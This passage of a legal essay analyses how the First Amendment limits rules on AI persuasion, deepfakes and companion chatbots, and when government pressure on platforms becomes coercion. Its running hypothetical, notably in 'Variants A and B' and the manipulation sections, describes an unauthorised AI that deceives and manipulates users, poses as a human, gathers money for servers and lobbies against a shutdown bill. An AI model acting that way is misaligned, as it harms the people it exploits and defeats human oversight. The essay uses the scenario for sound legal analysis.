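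The last category is speech integral to a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), union members picketed a company to make it agree to stop selling ice to non-union peddlers. Missouri law made such an agreement illegal, and the Court held that the picketers had no right to demand one. The same reasoning lets governments punish people for offering illegal goods or hiring someone to commit a crime, so it covers the job offers in variant C. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration, but only by interpreting it as a ban on intentionally soliciting or assisting specific unlawful acts.

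Most of these exceptions depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to apply to an AI that nobody authorised, because there is no person behind its words. A court might treat the system's evident goal as its intent. Or it might decide that the requirement exists to protect human speakers from punishment for mistakes, and does not apply when the government only wants to close accounts. The second approach seems more sensible to me, though it means accepting part of Salib's argument.

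### Why a lie is not enough

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a Californian water board, falsely introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. The government prosecuted him under a law against lying about military medals, which the Supreme Court struck down in *United States v. Alvarez*. Four justices concluded that falsehood alone does not remove a statement's protection, rejecting the government's argument that false statements have no value. They worried that the government could otherwise list subjects on which lying is a crime, and noted that it could expose false claimants more simply by publishing a database of real recipients. Two more justices agreed that the law was invalid but would have applied a test that was easier for the government to meet.

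In United States v. Alvarez (2012), which struck down a law against lying about military medals, the four-justice plurality accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or other valuable things, such as a job. Congress passed a narrower law in 2013 that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. For an AI that poses as human, whether it does so to obtain such a benefit therefore matters more than whether its claim is false.

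### Talk that is meant to change someone

An AI that befriends someone over weeks is more like a counsellor, a friend or a salesman than a speaker at a rally. The US Supreme Court most recently ruled on whether that kind of private talk is speech in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided eight to one on 31 March 2026.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, works with her clients only by talking, without prescribing medicine or using physical techniques. Some of them, including minors, want to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel more at ease with their bodies. A 2019 Colorado law barred licensed counsellors from any practice that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, including efforts to change behaviour or reduce same-sex attraction. It expressly allowed them to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition. Counsellors who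 broke the law risked a fine, probation or the loss of their licence. Colorado said it acted on mounting evidence linking conversion therapy with depression and suicide attempts.

Chiles challenged the law only as it applied to talk therapy and did not contest its ban on physical treatments. Two lower courts refused to block the law. They saw it as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so Colorado had to show only that it was rationally related to a legitimate interest.

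Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, rejected this. He reasoned that Chiles only speaks, and that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it treatment. A law can burden speech incidentally by restricting words because they are closely tied to a separate unlawful act, or by restricting an act for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone burning a flag. Colorado's law did neither. The clients wanted to do something lawful, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice. The law also favoured one viewpoint, because it let a counsellor help a client accept an identity but not change it.

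Colorado argued that states have always regulated poor medical care, including care delivered in words. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications, and that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates from 1976. He distinguished informed-consent rules because they accompany a physical procedure. He distinguished malpractice law because a patient must prove an injury, so speech that does no harm is not penalised, whereas Colorado punished the expression of a view. He also noted that American psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, so on Colorado's reasoning a legislature of that era could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients.

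In a concurrence joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, Justice Elena Kagan agreed because the law discriminated by viewpoint. She thought a rule based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question" in a counsellor's or doctor's office. Courts use strict scrutiny to catch governments suppressing ideas they dislike, and Kagan noted that the Court has often applied a less strict test where a rule carries no real risk of that.

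Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that Colorado was regulating a treatment that happened to consist of words. She reasoned that patients lack the knowledge to judge competing theories, so the law requires professionals to be competent and does not aim to promote debate in the consulting room. She also argued that medical standards always favour a viewpoint. For example, a state can stop a doctor from encouraging a patient's suicide, or a dietician from telling an anorexic patient to eat less. She warned that the decision might make it impossible to regulate harmful therapies that use only speech.

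The Court did not decide whether Colorado's law could survive strict scrutiny. It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that test (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026, *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*). Colorado seems likely to lose, because the Court said in its opinion that governments must nearly always abstain from rules based on viewpoint. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation site argues that the Court paid too little attention to the fact that the law protected only minors.

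*Chiles* did not involve a machine, so applying it to one-to-one conversation with an AI requires inference. If AI output is protected, a legislature probably cannot avoid strict scrutiny by calling a chatbot's words a product feature or a psychological technique. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, by NetChoice, a trade association that regularly sues over internet laws, also argues that the decision reaches well beyond counselling and into online speech. Colorado banned talk that "attempts to change" a person in certain ways, and a law against AI systems that try to change users' beliefs would have the same structure.

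The comparison has limits. The majority described a counsellor who starts without predetermined goals and helps consenting clients towards their own. The AI in the running case chooses its targets, has a goal before the conversation starts, and may hide it. A lower court could rely on those facts to reach a different result, though the majority's main point, that relabelling speech does not stop it being speech, does not depend on them. Gorsuch's treatment of malpractice also suggests that a lawsuit over proven harm, like the one Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on a kind of message. Kagan's opinion leaves room for rules on how AI companions treat users, if those rules take no side in any debate. Only two justices signed it, although Jackson would presumably defer to such a rule at least when it governed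 medical care.

### Defining manipulation

American law has no general definition of manipulation, but older areas of private law contain useful partial ones. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies assuming that the persuader will not act against their welfare. This definition fits an AI that a user trusts as a friend fairly well. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), school officials visited a teacher at home just after his arrest, when he had gone about forty hours without sleep, and pressed him to resign at once. A California appeals court allowed his suit to undo the resignation to proceed. The court considered factors such as the unusual time and place, the insistence on an immediate answer,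 the number of persuaders and the absence of an adviser.

Courts can apply this test without judging anybody's opinions, but it only remedies a particular transaction. A court can return the teacher's job or a recruit's money without anyone deciding in advance which sentences are unlawful. Legislatures that have tried to ban manipulation beforehand have had more trouble.

California's privacy law defines a "dark pattern" as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act barred businesses from using dark patterns to lead children into various harmful choices. On 12 March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed that this ban was probably too vague to be constitutional, according to the law firm Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). A law is too vague when ordinary people cannot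 tell what it forbids. Good arguments also affect decisions, so a rule against impairing decisions needs a clear way to tell influence from interference. The Californian definition is easier to apply to a hidden cancel button than to a conversation.

### Flattery and false intimacy

SB 1119, a 2026 Californian bill, tries to be more specific. It covers companion chatbots, AI products that simulate friendship or romance, and would limit how far they may flatter minors or claim a special understanding of them. It builds on SB 243, a 2025 law that requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them to take breaks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records that the state Senate approved SB 1119 by 39 votes to none. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that the Assembly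 passed it on 31 August and returned it to the Senate.

The state's case rests on children's vulnerability. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) accepts that these products can comfort people but warns of unintended harm, especially to child users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) says that they simulate human connection and that some lonely people have come to rely on them. A lonely fourteen-year-old whose chatbot tells him every night that nobody else understands him is less able to judge that claim than Vermont's doctors were to judge a sales pitch.

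FIRE objects to the bill on free-speech grounds, and case law gives the objection real support. A limit on flattery is content-based, like the sign code in *Reed*. Minors also have speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down California's restriction on selling violent video games to minors because the state's studies showed at most a correlation with aggression, not that the games caused it. California would probably need better evidence about chatbots than it had about games.

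The state's lawyers would want to cite Kagan's opinion in *Chiles* and argue that a limit on flattery takes no side in any debate. Even that argument might be hard to win. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court struck down a rule against registering disparaging trademarks, and four justices, including Kagan, considered the rule viewpoint-based because it allowed praise but not insults. A rule that let a chatbot criticise a child but not praise him would have the opposite bias. The part about special understanding looks safer. A chatbot that tells a child it understands him better than his parents do is making a claim about itself that its maker has no basis for, and consumer law has long dealt with such claims.

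### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida is using consumer law on a much larger scale. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply until the trial ends (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) and WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) list his demands. Apart from a limit on collecting young children's data, most of them raise speech questions to differing degrees. No court has ruled on them, so the right-hand column below is an assessment.

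| What Florida wants OpenAI to do | Likely position under the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safeguards and approval | Mostly a rule about engineering, though a developer could claim, as Barthold does, that training choices are expressive |
| Stop marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Strong for Florida if the marketing is misleading |
| Warn users of the risks at every login | Easier to defend if the warning is factual and uncontroversial, which "unsafe" may not be |
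| Stop offering ChatGPT to minors | Weak as a total ban, because minors have a right to most of what it produces |
| Stop ChatGPT claiming feelings or thought, or using the first person | Arguable for false claims about itself, weak for the word "I" |
| Stop it prolonging conversations to keep users engaged | Depends on whether a court can tell a lure from a useful follow-up question |

The last two demands target manipulation directly. According to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), which is sympathetic to the motion, they would also rule out language that presents the service as a trusted friend. A ban on the first person would be simple to enforce, an advantage given the vagueness ruling on dark patterns. But it would prohibit many harmless sentences, such as "I can't open that file", to prevent a few misleading ones.

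Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing its consumer-protection statute need only show that it will probably win, without separately proving irreparable harm. That may be right for advertising claims. But an order forbidding future speech before a trial is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional, so a state statute could not lower the standard for the demands about what ChatGPT may say. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards. The judge had not ruled on the motion when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

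### Election deepfakes

Laws against AI-made election fakes are a good test of whether *Alvarez* allows bans on political deception, since the fakes are plainly false and the stakes are high. California passed two in 2024, after Elon Musk and supporters of Donald Trump shared a fake video of Kamala Harris. The video's maker, Christopher Kohls, and others sued. One law, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He gave no opinion on the free-speech arguments, according to Colorado Politics (2025).

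Later that month, Mendez (2025) struck down AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed the fakes, under the First Amendment. The ruling, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, found that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, as Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) reports. The law covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects but not flattering ones. HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page from the legal group that represents Kohls, adds that the judge found the law's concept of electoral harm too vague and would not save any part of the law. California appealed in September 2025. The two sides filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit in January and March 2026, and the plaintiffs' brief also asks the court to reject AB 2655 on free-speech grounds.

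A federal court in Hawaii struck down that state's deepfake law too. The judge found that neither the fraud exception nor the defamation exception applied, because the law punished speech that merely carried a "risk of harming" a candidate or official, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*.

Minnesota's law, which makes sharing such deepfakes a crime, remains in force, but no court has upheld it on the merits. In *X Corp. v. Ellison*, X claimed that the law violated the First Amendment and Section 230. The court put the constitutional claims on hold while Kohls and a state legislator appealed in a separate case (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). In December 2025 the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim for lack of standing (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). X had not shown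 that it faced enforcement or had ever spread deepfakes with the intent the law requires, according to Bloomberg Law. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against Kohls and the legislator (MLex, *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*, 2026). It decided only that the trial judge had acted within her discretion in refusing an injunction.

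### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Simon's definition of manipulation requires deception, which means causing a false belief on purpose. But manipulation can also exploit people's weaknesses without deceiving them. Three examples show how differently the law treats deception and the exploitation of weakness.

Suppose an AI tells a man thirty true things about a shutdown bill, all chosen to match his fears, and nothing in the bill's favour. This is persuasion, even if it leaves him with a lopsided picture. A company that sold him a car this way might be liable for leaving out an important fact, but one-sided advocacy is normal in politics, and *Sorrell* protects tailoring it to the listener.

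An AI can manipulate someone without deceiving her. For example, it might wait until the night after her father's funeral to ask her to pay for a server, and tell her only the truth, including what the server is for. No First Amendment exception covers what the AI says, but a court could find undue influence because she trusted the AI and it chose the moment when she was least able to refuse. The court could then order the money returned, if the recipient could be found.

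The third example is the real case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse who posed online as a suicidal young woman, befriended depressed people and urged them to kill themselves, pretending that he would die too. Two of them killed themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of the state's law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. Because suicide was not a crime, his speech did not fall under the exception for speech integral to a crime, and after *Alvarez* the court would not treat lying as a separate exception. He clearly manipulated people by deception, but the law could punish him only for practical help with the act.

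### Variants A and B

In variant A, a government cannot use the effect of the AI's messages on people's minds as a reason to restrict them. The messages contain no lies and ask for nothing unlawful, and honest requests for money are protected speech. The man with the thirty facts has no legal claim, and the grieving woman has at most a claim to get her money back. A government that wants to act earlier needs a reason unrelated to persuasion, such as the danger of an uncontrolled system acquiring servers.

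In Variant B, the legal treatment of each lie depends on what the lie obtains. If the AI says the money will pay for an operation and spends it on servers, that is fraud. If it claims to be a nurse called Anna to make a friend, *Alvarez* probably protects the lie unless a separate rule on impersonation or disclosure applies. The same lie can become part of a fraud weeks later, if the friend sends money because she believes she is helping a nurse. The fraud exception then covers the request for money, but by that time the AI has already won her trust.

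The law has more difficulty restricting a lie that only leads people to write to their legislators. Suppose the AI falsely tells its friends that the shutdown bill would switch off hospital equipment, and fifty of them write to the legislature. The AI has not committed fraud in the ordinary sense, because it obtained no money, property or job from them, and it has not defamed anyone, because it named nobody. Writing to a legislator is also lawful. Judges have struck down deepfake laws in California and Hawaii that targeted more blatant political lies, and a ban on this kind of lie would probably fail for similar reasons.

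## When government pressure on platforms becomes coercion

A government that cannot ban the AI's lie about hospital equipment can still ask a platform to delete it. The platform is free to refuse, but it depends on government in many ways and may feel it has little choice when the official asking can hurt it. Lawyers call this informal pressure jawboning. American courts let officials persuade a company but not coerce it, so a case usually depends on which the official did.

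### Where persuasion ends

The leading case came from Rhode Island, where a state commission listed books and magazines it considered unfit for young people. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it wrote to a distributor on official stationery, mentioning its duty to recommend prosecutions to the attorney general and adding that local police had the lists. It wrote that cooperation would remove the need for a referral. A police officer then visited to check, and the distributor stopped selling the titles. The commission claimed it had only given advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats and so had not complied voluntarily.

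In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously applied this rule to a regulator. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance underwritten by Lloyd's of London, and some of these policies broke state law by covering intentional crimes. The NRA alleged that after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. The Court held that these facts, if true, amounted to coercion, whether the offer was treated as a threat to prosecute or a promise of leniency. Vullo could criticise the NRA, urge companies to drop it and punish the illegal policies, but she could not use her enforcement powers to suppress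 its advocacy.

In 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, still held that Vullo was immune from damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Lower courts use four questions to decide whether a message was coercive:

- What words and tone did the official use?
- Does the official have regulatory authority over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
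- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

No single answer decides a case. The Supreme Court uses the questions to help judge whether someone could reasonably understand the message, in context, as threatening government action in order to suppress speech.

A court can find coercion even when an official has limited power. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), the Seventh Circuit ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed credit-card companies to stop handling payments for a classified-advertising site. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found no coercion in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Amazon, which complained that the company promoted a book with false claims about Covid-19. The court reasoned that one senator could not punish Amazon and that Warren had not threatened to.

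Officials can also become responsible for a private company's decision if they encourage that decision strongly enough. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) but has said little about how much encouragement is too much. This uncertainty matters more to officials than the rule on threats, because threats are easy to avoid, while any warning to a platform encourages it a little to act.

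### What the agencies did in Murthy

The fullest record of how officials talk to platforms comes from *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). During the pandemic and around two elections, five parts of the federal government were in regular contact with social-media companies. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Louisiana, judged each one separately.

| Office | Contact with platforms | Fifth Circuit's finding |
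|---|---|---|
| White House | Questioned Facebook closely about its rules, pressed it to suppress vaccine posts, and publicly raised antitrust and liability reform | Coerced and significantly encouraged |
| Surgeon General | Issued a 2021 advisory urging platforms to change their algorithms and penalise repeat offenders; later asked them for information | Coerced and significantly encouraged, together with the White House |
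| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Met platforms, reported misinformation trends with sample posts, and checked facts on request | Significantly encouraged |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | Warned of false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and a possible Russian leak of hacked material | Coerced and significantly encouraged |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation until mid-2022 | Significantly encouraged |

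Officials' tone varied widely. Facebook had approached the CDC first, looking for reliable information to post. CISA typically told platforms that it would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, whatever they did with a report. The White House was much harsher. When Facebook declined to remove one widely viewed post, the White House's director of digital strategy wrote, "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another official told the company that the White House was considering its options.

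Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, and five social-media users later joined them. Three were doctors who questioned policies such as lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates. In July 2023 a federal trial judge, Terry Doughty, barred a long list of officials from urging or encouraging platforms in any manner to remove protected speech. The order could have stopped an agency from recommending the removal of a foreign propaganda account if its posts were protected. The Fifth Circuit narrowed it to a ban on coercing or significantly encouraging platforms, but still applied it to every platform and topic. The Supreme Court suspended the order and, on 26 June 2024, reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three.

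### Why the plaintiffs lost

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion deals only with standing. The Court rejected the plaintiffs' claim that they could sue as listeners. To sue over the removal of their own posts, they had to trace the removals to the officials, but the platforms had made every decision.

The platforms also had their own reasons to remove posts. Facebook had been removing health falsehoods since 2018, and it expanded its Covid-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it. Several times, platforms told the White House that a post it had flagged did not break their rules. A removal that followed a government email might therefore have happened anyway.

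The Court wanted evidence linking a particular plaintiff, platform, topic, official and date. The doctors pointed to restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, but the White House messages they relied on had gone to Facebook, and nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Hoft blamed the FBI's warnings about hacked material for the removal of a post about photographs of Hunter Biden. But Twitter had applied its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and the account it suspended belonged to Hoft's brother.

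Hines came closest to linking her restrictions to the government. Facebook deleted one of her organisation's groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official had suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups, and deleting a group is different from not recommending it. Facebook had also begun restricting her pages in October 2020, before President Biden took office. The Court was willing to assume that she could link one or two restrictions to the government. This was not enough for an order covering future conduct, because officials were sending far fewer messages about Covid-19 by the time she sued in August 2022. An order against officials also would not have stopped Facebook from enforcing rules it had chosen to keep.

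The Court did not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment, and in a footnote it expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test. In another footnote, it called many of Doughty's factual findings clearly erroneous, which weakens the plaintiffs' account. He had described a streamlined process for censorship requests, for example, when Twitter had only told an official how to report accounts like one impersonating the president's granddaughter.

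Barrett noted that tracing the past removals to officials would have settled the question of standing if the plaintiffs had sought compensation. But the Court had already made such claims very difficult in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), when it refused to let people seek damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. Together, the two rulings mean that a federal official who presses a platform hard for six months and then stops may never have to defend that conduct in court.

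### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for Hines on the merits. He limited his analysis to Hines, Facebook and the White House, and asked much the same questions as the Court had in *Vullo*.

Alito argued that Facebook is more exposed to the government than a newspaper because it relies on Section 230's shield against lawsuits, feared an antitrust suit, and needed American diplomats to settle a dispute with the European Union over moving data across the Atlantic. He pointed out that the White House press secretary had mentioned the president's support for antitrust enforcement in the same answer as a call to stop amplifying untrustworthy content. In July 2021 President Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and within days an aide announced that the White House was reviewing Section 230. As evidence of Facebook's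 reaction, Alito quoted its promises to do better and listed the stricter rules it adopted that August. A Facebook employee had also advised internally against a quarrel over moderation because of the "bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration", meaning issues like the data dispute.

Alito also thought the majority had raised the standard for causation. In an earlier case, the Court had let New York challenge a citizenship question on the census because some households would predictably refuse to answer, without requiring the state to identify which ones. He believed White House pressure had predictably affected at least some decisions about Hines.

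The internal email is Alito's best evidence, since it shows Facebook choosing its moderation policy partly by what it wanted from the government. But he cites no message in which the White House linked data transfers to moderation. Large companies always want something from government, so if their wish to please were enough to prove coercion, officials could hardly ask them for anything. The antitrust remarks are harder to excuse. The majority's answer on causation is also weaker for Hines than for the other plaintiffs, because White House pressure seems to have changed the rules Facebook applied to her posts. Its point about timing is stronger, because Alito's long account of the record includes very little about 2022, the year she sued.

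### Two consent decrees

The case went back to Judge Doughty, who allowed more evidence-gathering on standing. Then Donald Trump returned to office and signed an order accusing the previous administration of censorship, and the Justice Department stopped defending the officials. The parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 23 March 2026.

Two weeks later the State Department settled a separate suit by Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist. The department's Global Engagement Center, created to counter foreign propaganda, had supported NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. Both organisations rated American news sites and had called the two outlets unreliable. NewsGuard said that no State Department money had paid for its ratings. The plaintiffs argued that the government had become responsible for the ratings by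 funding and promoting these organisations, but the court never ruled on that.

The terms of the *Consent Decree* in the Western District of Louisiana differ considerably from those of the *Consent Decree* (2026) in the Eastern District of Texas.

| | Missouri decree, March 2026 | Daily Wire decree, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Surgeon General, CDC, CISA | State Department |
| How long | Ten years | Until 31 January 2036 |
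| Whose speech | The plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube | Protected speech of Americans and domestic media outlets, anywhere |
| What it forbids | Threatening platforms with punishment unless they suppress posts; dictating or vetoing moderation decisions | Using, recommending or funding tools meant to suppress, demonetise or fact-check that speech |
| What it allows | Giving platforms information; calling posts false; investigating crimes and national-security threats | Criticising speech; work against foreign threats; tools that trace the origin of foreign content |
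| Who can enforce it | The parties, after 15 business days' notice | The parties, after a longer notice process |

The Missouri decree does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had criticised their conduct more than that of any other office except the Surgeon General's. It also leaves out significant encouragement by officials and deals almost entirely with threats, which *Bantam Books* had already forbidden all officials to make. If an agency breaks the terms, the judge may only declare its statements void and order it to remove or retract them.

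The Daily Wire decree could affect defences against AI persuasion more. It limits State Department funding for media-literacy programmes if their purpose is to suppress or fact-check the protected speech of Americans, so it reaches some diffuse defences as well as chokepoints. A course that teaches people how chatbots persuade would probably be safe. A tool that labels American sites as spreading an AI's propaganda might not be, unless the department could show that the tool targeted a foreign operation.

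### What the decrees prove

In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, rejects three reactions to these decrees. The Justice Department described the Daily Wire settlement as righting a historic wrong, and The Daily Wire called it a landmark victory for free speech. Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, claimed that her state's decree acknowledges that the Biden administration censored posts about Covid-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election.

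DiResta's main point is that no court found any of this to be true. Under the Missouri decree, nobody may treat it as an admission, and the passage Hanaway relied on only repeats the plaintiffs' allegations. Two of Hanaway's three examples also began before Biden was president. A settlement is normally a bargain between opponents, but by 2026 the government agreed with the people suing it, and DiResta concludes that it wanted to lose.

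She has a stake in the argument because she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, part of a research partnership that reported election posts to platforms, and the *Murthy* plaintiffs accused that partnership of helping the government to censor. Her reading of the documents is still right, and anyone can check it against their text. But she goes too far when she writes that the Missouri decree preserves the agencies' right to do what they actually did. That is a fair description of the CDC and CISA, which mostly passed on information, but the decree does not cover the White House's messages, and no court has given a final ruling on them.

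### Pressure since 2025

The Trump administration has since faced its own jawboning claims, over software and online groups that help people report the movements of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

On 2 October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of ICE officers, according to EFF's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Apple complied. The app's creator, Joshua Aaron, sued in December. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government replied that he could not separate its criticism from Apple's independent reasons for removing the app. Aaron answered that Bondi herself had presented the removal as compliance with her demand. He also said he had dropped plans for an Android version after officials warned him he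 was under investigation. As of mid-November 2026, the court's docket showed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss.

A similar suit in Chicago has gone further. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", and the Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for storing and viewing videos of ICE activity. After Facebook disabled Rosado's group and Apple removed the app, Rosado and the Kreisau Group sued Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, but not the companies (Bloomberg Government, *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos*). Judge Jorge Alonso granted a preliminary injunction on 17 April 2026.

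Rosado had evidence of causation that the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. Techdirt reports that both companies had already reviewed the content and found that it met their rules, so the rules did not explain why they changed their minds after the government's demands. On coercion, Judge Alonso relied on remarks that fell short of an explicit threat. Bondi had boasted of getting the ICEBlock apps taken down and added that the department would not stop at arresting violent criminals. Noem had told platforms to be proactive against people who publish agents' details, and promised in the same post to prosecute those people. The judge called these remarks "intimations of a threat", in a passage quoted in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog. The government did not argue that the content was unprotected, according to AEI's *Online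 Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*.

The injunction, issued on 5 May, bars officials from demanding or pressing for the suppression of Rosado's group, or threatening Facebook over it. It is stricter than the Missouri decree, which bans only threats and direct control. In August Alonso refused to dismiss the case, and the Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi* lists it as ongoing. His ruling does not bind other judges, but it weakens Alito's prediction that subtle coercion would escape the courts, at least when officials boast about the result.

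The government's positions are hard to reconcile. On 23 March 2026, the date on the Missouri decree, it filed its opposition to Rosado's injunction. A week later it moved to dismiss Aaron's amended complaint, using the same argument about independent moderation that had defeated the Missouri plaintiffs.

Missouri has changed sides in a similar way. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then its attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that several of their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey demanded internal records on how the companies shaped answers, and suggested that biased answers could cost them the protection of Section 230. Because the state was pressing the companies about their own products' answers, they would not need the chain of inference that defeated Hines. Bailey could enforce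 Missouri's consumer-protection law, he named a possible penalty, and his complaint was about an opinion. The answers to three of the four questions therefore suggest coercion. On the remaining question, there is no public sign that any of the companies changed an answer because of the letters. No court has ruled on them.

The episode shows how officials could misuse a developer's control over its model. A developer who can train a chatbot not to recruit people for an unauthorised AI can also train it to rank presidents differently, and officials could ask for either in the same kind of letter.

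### The offices that no longer send warnings

An official may lawfully warn a platform about the AI in the running case, but the government has closed or cut back most of the offices that used to do this kind of work. All of them dealt mainly with foreign governments.

Congress stopped funding the Global Engagement Center in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memorandum disbanding the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared intelligence with platforms, and CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election misinformation. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere in her office.

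No court ordered these closures, and the law did not require them. CISA had stopped forwarding reports in mid-2022, a year before Doughty issued his injunction, and the Supreme Court threw out that injunction in *Murthy* before any of the closures happened. The Missouri decree lets agencies give platforms information that the companies are free to use as they wish. The closures were political decisions, and a later government could reverse them without changing the First Amendment.

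Litigation may still have made officials more cautious. A civil servant who has watched colleagues go through years of lawsuits over their emails has good reason not to send one. Such caution is a problem when the warning is about an AI, because each platform sees only its own part of the network and somebody has to alert the others.

### Four messages to a platform

Suppose an official at the Justice Department learns that the AI in the running case is using several thousand accounts on one social network. The department can bring criminal and antitrust cases, so the platform will take any message from it seriously. No court has ruled on messages about an AI like this, but earlier rulings give a fairly clear idea of whether each of four possible messages would count as coercion.

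In the first, the official sends a list of accounts, the evidence that one AI runs them all, and an offer to answer questions. This is lawful because the official asks for nothing and the platform can check the evidence against its own rules. In variant B, where the AI poses as human, the platform could often remove the accounts under those rules alone.

The second message adds, "These accounts break your rules on fake identities, and we urge you to remove them today." This is probably lawful too, because *Vullo* lets officials argue forcefully for what they want. The remaining risk comes from the Fifth Circuit's idea of significant encouragement, which the Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected. The risk is greater in variant A, because an account that openly belongs to an AI may break no rule. The official would then be asking the platform to go beyond its policies, as the White House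 did in 2021.

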